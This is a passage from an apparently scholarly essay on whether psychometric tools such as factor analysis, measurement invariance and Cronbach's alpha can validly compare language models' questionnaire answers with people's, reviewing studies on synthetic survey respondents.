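The rule can also mislead when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose a researcher compares 10,000 people with 100 rows from a model, and the baseline discrepancy is 4 in both groups. The baseline chi-square is then about 40,000, and the shared loadings will be almost exactly the human ones. If those loadings fit the model's rows badly enough to raise chi-square by 200, CFI still falls by only about 0.005, which passes. With 100 people instead, the baseline chi-square would be about 800, and a rise of only 100 would lower CFI by more than 0.1.

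Multi-group CFA cannot detect an intercept difference that is the same for every item, because it looks exactly like a difference in the trait. If the scale in the example had only its three forward-keyed items, scalar invariance would hold perfectly, and the researcher would conclude that models are half a point more extraverted than people, when models are actually less extraverted.

Keeping the fourth item would not necessarily help. Full invariance is rare in survey data, so many researchers accept partial invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues say that two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough for this. A researcher who let the intercept of "Don't talk a lot" differ between the groups would reach the same wrong conclusion from the other three items. Models' answers often contain a strong response bias, so the one item that disagrees with the others may be the most informative.

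### An experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind between people and models. It covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, all now superseded. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* is a workshop version of the same paper.

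The researchers first gave each model the 50-item IPIP questionnaire without a persona and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They measured agree bias, the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items after reverse-scoring. It was close to zero on average for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, while the other two models were far outside the usual human range. Meyer and colleagues later used a bias estimate half as large, which would put the three models between 0.3 and about 0.75 points.

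For the factor analysis, the researchers used a different questionnaire, the BFI-2, which Soto and John introduced in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. It measures each Big Five trait through three narrower facets, with four items per facet and 60 in total. Each model answered as 100 personas, once with the items presented separately and once with them presented together. A few short statements described each persona, for example as a vegan who works in marketing. The researchers ran the GPT models at a temperature of 0 and counted refusals as neutral answers.

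A third version used no personas. Instead, the researchers set the answer to the first item to one of its five options. At a temperature of 0, this should produce little more than five different sets of answers, even in 100 runs, so it is unsurprising that most of the factor models could not be estimated on these data.

A principal component analysis of human answers to the BFI-2 gives five clear blocks. Each component has high loadings on the items of one trait, with opposite signs for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. None of the three models produced these blocks in any version. GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items when it answered as personas.

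The researchers then fitted three kinds of CFA model to the persona data: a one-factor model of each trait, a model of each trait with three facet factors, and a model of all five traits together. The alphas and the fit results for the first two kinds of model are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor | RMSEA, one factor | CFI, three facets | CFI, five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
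| Llama 2, joint | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, separate | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5, joint | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5, separate | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4, joint | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, separate | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

All the alphas reach the usual threshold of 0.70, but all the language models' fit values miss the usual cutoffs. Llama 2 with joint presentation is the most extreme case. Its alpha is higher than people's, but its RMSEA is 0.65. Sühr and colleagues conclude that neither alpha nor omega is meaningful when the CFA fails. They are right about omega, but alpha can still be a lower bound on reliability because it doesn't depend on a factor model.

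The comparison between people and GPT-4 is unclear because the three-facet models were probably set up differently for each. One-factor models fit GPT-4's answers with joint presentation almost exactly as well as they fit people's. The big difference appears with three facets, where the human CFI rises to 0.90 and GPT-4's falls to 0.55. However, the published code forces the three facets to be uncorrelated, and three uncorrelated facets of four items each can't give an alpha above 0.82, even if the items within each facet are identical. GPT-4's alphas were 0.90 and 0.92, so this model was bound to fit its answers badly. The human alpha of 0.87 is also too high for uncorrelated facets, but the human CFI comes from Soto and John's own analysis, which presumably allowed the facets to correlate.

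The five-trait comparison has problems too. The human figure comes from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire instead of the BFI-2, and with only 100 rows for 60 items, chi-square tends to be too high even when the structure is right. By a standard approximation, a perfectly correct five-trait model would have an RMSEA of about 0.06 in a sample this small. Llama 2's RMSEA of 0.39 with joint presentation is far too high for sample size to explain, but sample size may explain part of the gap between GPT-4's 0.12 and the 0.07 for people.

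None of the models' answers fitted any of the human factor structures acceptably, so Sühr and colleagues did not run a multi-group CFA or test whether loadings or intercepts were equal between people and models. Their evidence therefore concerns only the configural level. The missing blocks in the component analysis and the bias towards agreement are its strongest parts, since neither depends on how they set up the CFA.

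In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues report that the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a standardised loading on openness of 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 repeated runs of GPT-4. They conclude that the item cannot measure personality in language models. But standardised loadings depend on how much the trait varies within each group, whereas metric invariance concerns unstandardised loadings. Equal unstandardised loadings would produce these values if the standard deviation of openness were about 2.9 times as large among people as among the runs and the error variance were the same. A difference of that size is plausible for repeated runs. It would not explain why the item also had a loading of −0.21 on conscientiousness for GPT-4, although with 100 runs some of that could be chance.

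In a newer test at the configural level, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Each model was one respondent, so the variation did not depend on personas. The five-factor structure again did not appear, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in total scores. The researchers had first checked whether the items made sense for language models. The original items did not meet their standard for content validity, but items adapted for models could. Unsuitable wording is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the missing structure.

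### From failed invariance to invalid comparison

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on agreeableness, people average 3.7, and a researcher concludes that the model is more agreeable than the average person. The argument against this conclusion has four premises:

1. A group's average score depends on its average trait level and on the intercepts and loadings of the items.
2. A difference in average scores therefore shows a difference in the trait only if the intercepts and loadings are equal, or if the researcher knows how they differ and can correct for it.
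3. Intercepts and loadings can be equal only if the same items depend on the same factors in both groups.
4. In models' answers, the items do not group by trait as they do in people's answers.

It follows that the difference of 0.5 does not show that the model is more agreeable.

The first two premises restate the factor model's equation for average answers, so anyone who accepts the model has to accept them. The third follows from the definition of the levels. The fourth is the weakest, because it is an empirical claim about particular tables of answers, and different personas or a different sample of models could give a different structure.

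The argument shows only that the comparison lacks support. The model may really be more agreeable. Sühr and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that either the models lack human personality or the tests measure something else in them, and that applying the tests is futile in both cases. That conclusion is too strong if the aim is only to describe how a model answers, which doesn't require a shared trait.

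### The objection that human groups also fail

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, object to judging models by CFA and measurement invariance. They study how well a model plays a described person, not whether it has a personality of its own. They argue that human groups often fail the same tests, and that a model can hardly be expected to resemble people more closely than people from different countries resemble each other. They compare CFA to a microscope and say the field needs a telescope, meaning a method that can show whether simulations are improving while they are still poor.

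Bai and colleagues are right about the human evidence. They cite a study in which CFI was generally below 0.90 for extraversion and openness across countries. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that earlier reviews found limited evidence of invariance for personality questionnaires. Invariance can fail even between languages within the same country. *Life satisfaction around the world* compared language versions of one scale within six countries and found configural invariance in all six but scalar invariance in none.

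Most of these failures are milder than those of the models, because the overall structure holds and only the loadings or intercepts differ. But configural failures, in which the structure itself does not hold, also occur in people. *Personality traits across countries* describes a study of illiterate indigenous farmers in the Amazon in which researchers found only two of the five traits.

The fit of a factor model is a poor measure of how well a language model simulates people. In the study by Sühr and colleagues, GPT-4 and people had nearly the same CFI for a one-factor model, although their component loadings looked very different. Fit can also improve simply because the items correlate more weakly, and a simulation could get much better without ever passing a fixed cutoff for fit.

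The appropriate benchmark for a model is a second human sample from the population it simulates, with as many rows as the model provides. Two random samples of Belgian adults, for example, should pass an invariance test because they come from the same population. A model that simulates Belgian adults has to match only them, and it could do so better than a sample of people from Togo does. Differences between countries therefore don't show that models cannot be expected to pass.

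Comparing models with people also shows when the expected structure is at fault. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared people with models given those people's earlier survey answers. In one of its data sets, the human answers did not separate cleanly into the Big Five, so a model's failure to produce five clean groups there would not have shown that it differed from people.

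The objection is much weaker when someone compares a model's average with human norms. When two human groups fail scalar invariance, researchers don't conclude that the test is irrelevant. *Normal Personality, the Dark Triad, Proactive Attitude and Perceived Employability* found that a personality questionnaire did not reach scalar invariance across Belgium, Switzerland and Togo, and concluded that researchers should not compare its average scores between those countries. The same reasoning applies to comparing a model with a human norm.

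Bai and colleagues' own method depends on such a comparison. They gave personas to a DeepSeek model, plotted average Big Five scores against the personas' ages, and checked how closely the curves matched human ones. More detailed and realistic personas produced closer matches. But if the model's intercepts differ from people's, the curves can match even when the underlying trait levels differ, as with the two averages of 3.5 in the invented example. The shape of a curve is safer evidence than its height, because a bias that is the same at every age moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

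Psychologists disagree about how much invariance matters. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that it is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparative research in psychology. Researchers who agree still need to know how much different intercepts could distort a comparison. The agree bias in the 2023 study allows a rough estimate. A bias of 0.75 points, as in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, would raise the average on a scale with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items by 0.75 × (8 − 2)/10, or 0.45 points. That is more than half a standard deviation on a typical human Big Five scale. If the scale had equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, this bias would cancel out of the average, but intercept differences specific to single items would remain.

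## Synthetic respondents that stand in for people

Researchers who use a language model in place of survey participants claim only that its answers in the roles of many different people resemble the answers such people would give, not that the model has a personality. They call each role's set of answers a synthetic respondent. Resemblance is easier to test than a claim about the model's traits, because researchers can compare every statistic with its value in a human sample. If alpha on a scale is 0.80 for people, it should also be about 0.80 for synthetic respondents representing the same population, and an alpha of 0.90 is as wrong as one of 0.70.

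### Simulated answers with the expected structure

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence in favour of synthetic respondents. The researchers ran four preregistered studies, each with about 300 British adults simulated by GPT-4o-mini, a model that has since been superseded. Each prompt gave the simulated person's age, gender and usually ethnicity, followed by all the items of a scale. Each simulated person answered three differently worded prompts at a temperature of 1, and the researchers averaged the three answers to each item.

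Two of the studies used existing scales and tested whether the simulated answers had the published structure. In the other two, the researchers wrote new items, had experts screen them, and used an exploratory analysis of simulated answers to choose the items and factors. They then recruited about 300 people and ran a CFA on those people's answers.

| Scale | Answers in the CFA | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR | Metric invariance | Scalar invariance |
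|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change, 15 items | Simulated | 0.827 | 0.100 | 0.102 | No | No |
| Confidence with computers, 25 items | Simulated | 0.945 | 0.091 | 0.022 | Partly | No |
| Shame and guilt about using AI, 9 items (new) | Human | 0.963 | 0.080 | 0.047 | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety about AI, 13 items (new) | Human | 0.943 | 0.088 | 0.086 | Yes | Yes |

Cipriani and colleagues count the intended structure as confirmed in three of the four studies. This is slightly generous, since the RMSEA in two of those three is above their own limit of 0.08. They suggest several reasons why the structure was not confirmed in the climate change study, including the five-point rating scale and misinformation in the training data, but one failed study is not enough to tell which is right.

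The results on the new scales are the most impressive, because GPT-4o-mini could not have seen the human answers. Its training data ended in October 2023, and people gave those answers in February and March 2025. However, experts had already screened the items, and anyone who reads statements about shame, guilt and feeling like an impostor can guess roughly how they will group. The study doesn't show that the simulated answers added anything to that guess.

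The simulation was much worse at reproducing individuals' scores. For the computer scale, the researchers matched each simulated person to a real one of the same age and gender. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.26, whether the two scores came from the same subscale or different ones. The simulation therefore captured a general difference in confidence, probably by age and gender, and nothing specific to any subscale.

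The score variances also differed from the human ones in all four studies. Part of this difference may be due to the design, because averaging three answers removes some of their random variation.

Petrov and colleagues found no such structure in 2024 with demographic personas at a temperature of 0. The structure may have appeared here because, with a temperature of 1 and all the items in one prompt, random sampling can make each run a slightly different respondent. Cipriani and colleagues warn that all their rows are draws from a single model, and that it may be a category error to treat random variation between draws as differences between people.

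GPT-4o did fairly well on the Academic Motivation Scale, which has 28 items and seven subscales. The model invented 2,000 students, then filled in the scale for each of them at a temperature of 0. Parallel analysis suggested seven factors, and the seven-factor CFA had a CFI of 0.908, an RMSEA of 0.082 and an SRMR of 0.065. But the model had described each student's academic personality, learning style and motivation in three sentences, so it had written the trait into the persona before answering any items. The weakest factor was amotivation, the absence of any reason to study. Two of its four items had loadings of only 0.35 and 0.32, possibly because few of the invented students lacked motivation. There was no human sample for comparison.

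De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) show in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* that questionnaire answers can separate cleanly into traits even when the relations between the traits are wrong. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people and complete a ten-item Big Five questionnaire for each. They shuffled the items, repeated every questionnaire ten times and averaged the answers. A principal component analysis gave five almost perfectly separate components, with main loadings between 0.84 and 0.97 in absolute value.

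The questionnaire has two items per trait, and they are often near opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". A model that understands these words will answer them in opposite ways for any persona, which is enough to produce five pairs. The correlations between traits are a harder test, and several were far from the published human values:

| Correlation | GPT-4 personas | People |
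|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Neuroticism and openness | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Extraversion and psychopathy | 0.50 | 0.01 |

When de Winter and colleagues generated four more sets of 2,000 personas, including one of film characters, these correlations changed with the set.

### 37 models in the roles of 263 employees

In August 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė published a much more detailed comparison. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items in early 2020. The items form 12 subscales from four questionnaires, which cover work performance, attitudes to change, work engagement and change engagement. The change engagement questionnaire is less well validated than the others.

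The 37 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered as 100 of the real employees. The prompt listed 11 facts about the employee, such as age, education, managerial role and how relevant recent changes at work had been to them, but none of the employee's own answers. In the main condition, the model answered all 68 items at once.

The models reproduced many broad patterns in the human data. Items from the same subscale correlated more strongly than items from different ones, and managers scored higher than other staff. The models also followed the items' keying, as forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in the raw answers of all 31 models checked, at −0.52 on average.

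This is consistent with Meyer and colleagues' finding that response bias dominates the differences between models, because here every row in a table comes from the same model. If that model always rates statements a little too high, the bias is the same in every row and adds nothing to the covariances.

### Alpha above the human value

Alpha was higher in the models' answers than in people's for 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, with a median difference of 0.05. A difference of this size in a single combination could be due to chance. If a six-item subscale has a true alpha of 0.80, about 95% of samples of 100 respondents will give a value between 0.73 and 0.85. But chance would not produce higher alphas for so many models on so many subscales.

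Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high alphas to the narrow range of the models' answers. An item's standard deviation was typically about half the human value. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because alpha doesn't change when all the differences between respondents shrink by the same proportion. An invented six-item example shows what else has to change for alpha to rise. As before, P is the variance of the shift that a row adds to every item, and R is the variance specific to single items.

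| | P | R | Standard deviation of an item | Correlation between two items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Everything shrinks equally | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Item-specific variation shrinks more | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Alpha rises only in the last row, where the answers have lost more of the variation specific to particular items than of the variation in respondents' overall level. Real employees may love their work but hate getting up for it, or welcome change in general but resent the latest reorganisation. Synthetic employees have fewer of these mixed reactions. Researchers would normally welcome a higher alpha in a study with human participants, but a synthetic sample with an alpha above the human value is a warning that its answers are too consistent.

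This matters when someone uses synthetic answers to decide how long a scale should be. In the example, five items would give an alpha of 0.82 for the synthetic respondents, so a researcher aiming for 0.80 might drop the sixth item. But with people, the five-item scale would have an alpha of 0.77.

Other researchers have also found that simulated answers are too coherent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Shi and Haupt, whose simulated philosophers' opinions correlated too strongly across questions, and Chidichimo and others, who observed that models answer "too consistently". It also cites Moon and others, who could not reproduce the correlations in the World Values Survey with either personas or further training.

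### Subscales that merge

The coherence extends across subscales that people keep apart. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares correlations between two subscales with correlations inside them:

HTMT = average correlation between items on different subscales / average correlation between items on the same subscale

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between items on different subscales by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each subscale. If items correlate at 0.50 within each subscale and at 0.45 across them, the ratio is 0.90. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means the two subscales are not measuring distinguishable things.

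In the human data, 33% of subscale pairs from the same questionnaire exceeded that limit, compared with an average of 67% among the models. Two models exceeded it on 11 of the 12 pairs, and only Qwen 3.5 397B did as well as people.

A factor model with one general factor and several narrower ones gave a similar result. On all four questionnaires, the general factor accounted for a larger share of the common variance in the language models' answers than in people's, by 0.08 to 0.12. For work performance, the share was 0.45 for people and 0.58 for the language models. The language models' answers seem to reflect a single good-to-bad rating of each employee more than the employees' own answers do.

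Similar problems arise when researchers ask whether the factors themselves match. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the loadings a and b of the same items in two groups:

φ = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, measures how similar two sets of factor loadings are. Identical patterns give a value of 1, and psychologists usually accept 0.85 as a fair match. But φ can be high even when the match is meaningless. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people, and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in a model. The items rank differently, yet φ is 0.98 because all the loadings are positive and similar in size.

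To allow for this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels in each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ each time. They searched for the best pairing of the model's factors with the human ones, which raises φ further, so they repeated the search after every shuffle.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
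| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Engagement with work | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

On work performance, the seven models that did not beat chance had no valid factor solution, so every model that could be tested beat chance. Without the shuffled comparison, engagement with work would have looked like the best match of the four. A high φ within the range of chance is no evidence for the structure, but it doesn't prove the structure wrong either, since a test with 17 or 18 items can miss a real but imperfect match.

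The researchers had also planned to check invariance with CFA, using the fall in CFI, but dropped this check because the three-factor models often failed to converge with samples of this size. The most detailed recent comparison of synthetic respondents with people therefore has no CFA results, and its evidence on structure comes from exploratory analysis.

### Profiles that determine too much

Synthetic respondents mostly gave stable answers when questioned repeatedly. Each of 31 models answered 20 times for each of 30 employees. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in scale scores that comes from differences between employees, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across models, with a median of 0.87. For 23 models it was at least 0.78, the average from published studies in which people answered twice.

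That stability comes from the profile in the prompt, which is the only thing that distinguishes one synthetic employee from another. A value of 0.87 means that 11 facts about a person determine 87% of the variance in the scores. Real people are stable for reasons that the profile mostly leaves out. In *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up from October 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to predict each employee's answers by regression on the same profile. The predictions were only 1.0% better than using the frequencies of other people's answers.

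On the reverse-keyed item "I don't like changes", the models' answers tracked the profile's rating of how relevant recent changes had been more closely than the employees' real answers. Across the 30 employees, a model's average answer for a person correlated with that person's real answer at only 0.05 on average, and at 0.26 for the best model. Its correlation with the relevance rating was −0.72, compared with −0.14 for real answers in the full human sample. One 29-year-old woman had rated the changes as highly relevant to her but answered 4 out of 5 on the item, the strongest dislike of change in the group. Gemini 3 Flash answered 2 for her in 19 of 20 runs and 1 in the other.

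If one fact in the profile determines a model's answers to many items, those items will covary and alpha will rise. This plausibly explains much of the excess coherence, but the model answered all 68 items together, so its earlier answers may also have influenced later ones. In a smaller test with five models, the researchers split the questionnaire into separate requests, and the subscale scores shifted considerably. With 12 requests, one for each subscale, the average shift for Llama 4 Maverick was 1.26 standard deviations of the individual changes. The researchers did not recalculate alpha or the factors for the split questionnaires, so it is unknown how much the influence of earlier answers contributed to the coherence.

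Having the models answer for the same employees in English instead of Lithuanian also changed the average rating of an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. Temperature had no effect distinguishable from chance.

Telling six models to use the full scale and vary their answers as real people do widened the spread of their ratings, but the pattern of correlations between items came no closer to the pattern in human answers. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees changed almost nothing.

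### A statistical generator without a language model

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined several comparisons into a similarity score between 0 and 1. The comparisons cover the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, alpha on one scale, differences between demographic groups, and the indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance through engagement.

They then scored a Gaussian copula, a generator that contains no language model. It uses a human sample to determine how often people choose each rating on each item and how strongly the items correlate. To create a respondent, the software draws one normally distributed number per item, with the right correlations between them, and converts the numbers into ratings. If 10% of people answered 1 to an item, the lowest tenth of the numbers for that item become 1.

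| Source of the 100 rows | Similarity to all 263 employees |
|---|---|
| The real answers of the same 100 employees | 0.89 |
| Gaussian copula based on the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| MiniMax M3, the best language model | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the worst language model | 0.59 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to either side. The copula used the answers of 163 people who were also in the reference sample, while the language model was given no one's answers, so matching the copula could be considered an achievement. MiniMax M3 also scored clearly higher than the copula when the researchers gave more weight to group differences and the indirect effect.

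The copula doesn't read the items and has no representation of a person, yet its rows have nearly the right alpha and correlations. It is most useful as a demonstration that these statistics can be right in a table where nobody, real or simulated, has answered a question. Alpha also barely separated the good models from the bad ones, because every model came within 0.08 of the human value on the 18-item scale used for the score.

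The October study repeated the comparison with 47 language models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. MiniMax M3 was still the best model and level with the copula. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored a second group of 100 real employees, who did worse than the best models, so with 100 rows the overall score cannot show whether a model is as good as a real sample.

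More specific tests can distinguish language models' answers from human ones. In the August study, a classifier given one synthetic row and one human row ranked them correctly 99% of the time for the median model and 97% for the model whose rows were hardest to distinguish. For the copula's rows, it did no better than guessing.

### Item meaning as a source of structure

Unlike the copula, a language model can read the items. Reading alone may be enough to produce much of the structure found in people's answers. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) used language software much simpler than today's models to calculate how similar in meaning the items of several workplace surveys were. These similarities explained 60% to 86% of the variance in the patterns of people's responses.

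A more recent language model, trained to predict correlations between items from their text, can estimate the reliability of scales in general before anyone has answered them. Its estimates of reliabilities and of correlations between scales each correlated with the human values at 0.84. Its predictions of correlations between individual items were less accurate, with an average error of 0.17.

A model can therefore produce high alphas and recognisable factors without simulating individuals. When its earlier answers are in its context, it only has to rate related statements consistently.

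Some evidence suggests that seeing the other answers matters. The October study included 14 "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for every rating of every item instead of writing text. No explicit shared respondent links the distributions for different items. Of the 47 ordinary models, 33 reproduced the human pattern of item correlations better than any decision model did. However, the two groups also differed in the language of the profile and in how they produced their answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

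Simple similarity of meaning between items only partly predicts how people's answers correlate. *semanticfa* (2026) tested this with the answers of 874,434 people to a 50-item questionnaire covering five domains. Across all pairs of items, similarity correlated with the human correlations at 0.46, so it explained about a fifth of their variance. It failed most obviously on reverse-keyed items. People's raw answers to a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item from the same domain correlated at −0.34 on average, but the software rated these pairs as no more or less similar than pairs from different domains. The models in the Lithuanian study did follow the keying, which takes a better understanding of the items than a similarity score provides.

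It is also hard to separate meaning from shared words. *When Respondents Are Scarce*, another paper from October 2026, examined how much more similar items of the same factor are than items of different factors. It reports that shared words alone reproduced 83% of this contrast, while paraphrasing the items left 84% of it intact. Most of the structure was therefore visible both in the words and in their meaning.

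None of this implies that people lack traits. People read the items too, and a sociable person has good reason to agree with two statements about being sociable. If the items' meaning shapes human answers, a good simulation should reproduce its effects. But a match in structure is then weak evidence that the model has captured anything about the people it is supposed to represent.

### Published scales in the training data

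The structure in a model's answers could also come from memorized training data. Most established questionnaires are public, as are scoring keys showing which items belong together and articles reporting loadings, alphas and typical scores. A model trained on these documents could reproduce the published structure even where the items' meanings would not suggest it.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether the models had memorized the questionnaire items. They gave each model an item's number and asked for its Lithuanian text, or showed it one item and asked for the next. The highest rate of nearly exact recall was 4.7%, and 22 of the 37 models recalled nothing. Recall had almost no correlation with the similarity score (rank correlation −0.04).

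They conclude that verbatim memory doesn't explain the models' performance, which is convincing for the Lithuanian wording. The correlation adds little because the recall rates vary so little, from 0% to 4.7%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also often replied that they didn't know, which counts as no recall whatever the reason.

More importantly, a model doesn't need the Lithuanian text to know a questionnaire's structure. Three of the four questionnaires are translations of well-known scales, and GLM 5.1 wrote out the structure of the performance questionnaire in English while trying to recall it. Structure carries over easily between languages. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* describes a study in which patterns calculated from the English meaning of items also predicted Norwegians' answers. The researchers who tested GLM 5.1 acknowledge that their probe can't rule out knowledge of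 the English versions, and they propose repeating their study with a newly written questionnaire.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

If a scale's items and human answers appeared after a model's training data ended, the model cannot be answering from memory of that scale. The two AI scales of Cipriani and colleagues meet this condition, so memory of the scales is not a plausible explanation. Meaning remains a possible explanation, because a model can read a new item as easily as an old one.

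To test whether a model knows more than the meaning of the items, a researcher can compare three sets of correlations for the same pairs of items: those in people's answers, those in the model's answers, and those predicted from the text. The partial correlation measures how well the model matches people beyond what the text predicts:

partial correlation = (r_PM − r_PT × r_MT) / √((1 − r_PT²) × (1 − r_MT²))

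Suppose a prediction based on the items' text correlates at 0.6 with the item correlations in people's answers and at 0.8 with those in the model's. If the model's item correlations match people's at 0.50, the partial correlation controlling for the text prediction is only 0.04, so the items' meaning accounts for nearly all of the match. If they match at 0.70, the partial correlation is 0.46, so the model has captured something that the text prediction missed. The model could still have memorized it, so the test should use a new scale.

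Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, used a similar design. They gave three current models part of a real person's answers and asked for the rest. As a baseline, they used software that always chose the answer most similar in wording and meaning to one the person had already given. They used two surveys, a publicly available one on automated cars and one on light electric vehicles that has never been published online.

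The models always beat the baseline on the public survey. Their lead was smaller on the unpublished one, and it disappeared when they had only 20% of a person's answers. At that level, the better version of the baseline reproduced the shape of the human covariances more closely than any of the models did. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models could not use remembered answers for the unpublished survey and relied on general meaning instead. They also note that automated cars are a more widely studied topic, so the models' training data may have covered the subject better without including the survey answers.

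When the models had at least half of a person's answers, a CFA on the completed data also recovered the human factor structure, whereas a CFA on the baseline's data never converged. This result favours language models, though the real answers in the table supplied much of the structure.

Predicting held-out answers is the most direct test of whether a model simulates individuals, because knowing how items relate in general is not enough to predict a particular person's answers. Another test would compare two populations whose answers to the same items have different structures. The meaning of the items alone would predict roughly the same structure for both, but a model that simulates people should reproduce the difference when its personas change from one population to the other.

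### Piloting a scale and replacing a sample

The evidence supports some uses of synthetic respondents early in questionnaire development. A researcher with 30 draft items can ask a model to answer them as several hundred people, then look for items that don't group with the rest. The new scales of Cipriani and colleagues show that a structure chosen this way can also fit people's answers. The meaning of the items may explain that success, so the researcher should also try grouping them by text similarity, which takes less computation, because synthetic answers are worth collecting only if they do better than that.

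Even in a pilot, some decisions should wait for data from people. Alpha is likely to be too high in synthetic data, so researchers can't use it to decide how many items to keep. The models also merge subscales that people distinguish, so a merged pair is weak evidence that people would merge them too. A researcher who relied on it might discard a useful distinction.

Synthetic answers are a poor basis for planning the size of a study. In the Lithuanian data, 36 of the 37 models got the direction of the indirect effect right, but the median size was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in people. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a researcher who planned for 0.42 would recruit only about a seventh of the people needed. The models' pooled answers also gave significant results for four of seven indirect effects for which the human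 data showed no clear evidence.

Replacing a human sample is the most demanding use of synthetic respondents, because every later analysis depends on the relations in the data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested these relations by predicting employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement. A regression fitted to data from real employees explained 28% of the variance in performance among other real employees. Regressions fitted to data from synthetic employees had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average score for everyone. Four language models matched the human result, but MiniMax M3, which had the highest similarity score, had an R² of −0.24. A researcher would have needed human data to identify the four.

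## What reliability and factor fit can support in a validity claim

A synthetic respondent only has to resemble a person. Researchers who report alpha or factor fit as evidence about the language model itself are claiming more, often without specifying what. "The model scores reliably on agreeableness" may mean that it gives the same answers every time, that it can play agreeable and disagreeable characters, that it is more agreeable than other models, or that it has a disposition that will affect how it treats users. Each claim requires different rows in the data matrix and different evidence.

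| Claim | Rows needed | What alpha and CFA could show | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model answers consistently | Repeated runs and prompt variants | Nothing; with separate presentation, expected alpha across repeated runs is 0 for steady and erratic models alike | The spread of scores across runs and wordings |
| This prompt setup produces coherent roles | Many different personas | Whether a trait's items move together across roles, and whether the traits stay distinct | Several wordings per role, and behaviour in the same roles |
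| These models differ on a trait | Many unrelated models, each averaged over its runs | Whether the models' answers share a factor that follows the keying | Checks for response bias and social desirability, and an outside measure of the same models |
| This model has the trait and will act on it | Runs from before and after a change to the trait, for example by further training | Whether the items change together when the trait changes | The predicted behaviour, in conversations that contain no questionnaire |

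Alpha is most useful for comparing models. Suppose many models answer a balanced agreeableness scale, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 rating points and an alpha of 0.95. Psychologists would then calculate the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement is 0.11 points when alpha is used as the estimate of reliability. Two models' scores therefore have to differ by about 0.31 points (1.96 × √2 × 0.11) before the choice of items becomes an unlikely explanation. If alpha were 0.70, they would have to differ by 0.76 points. This calculation helps a researcher decide whether a difference in scores is large enough to interpret, but it doesn't establish that the models differ in agreeableness.

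### Three theories of validity

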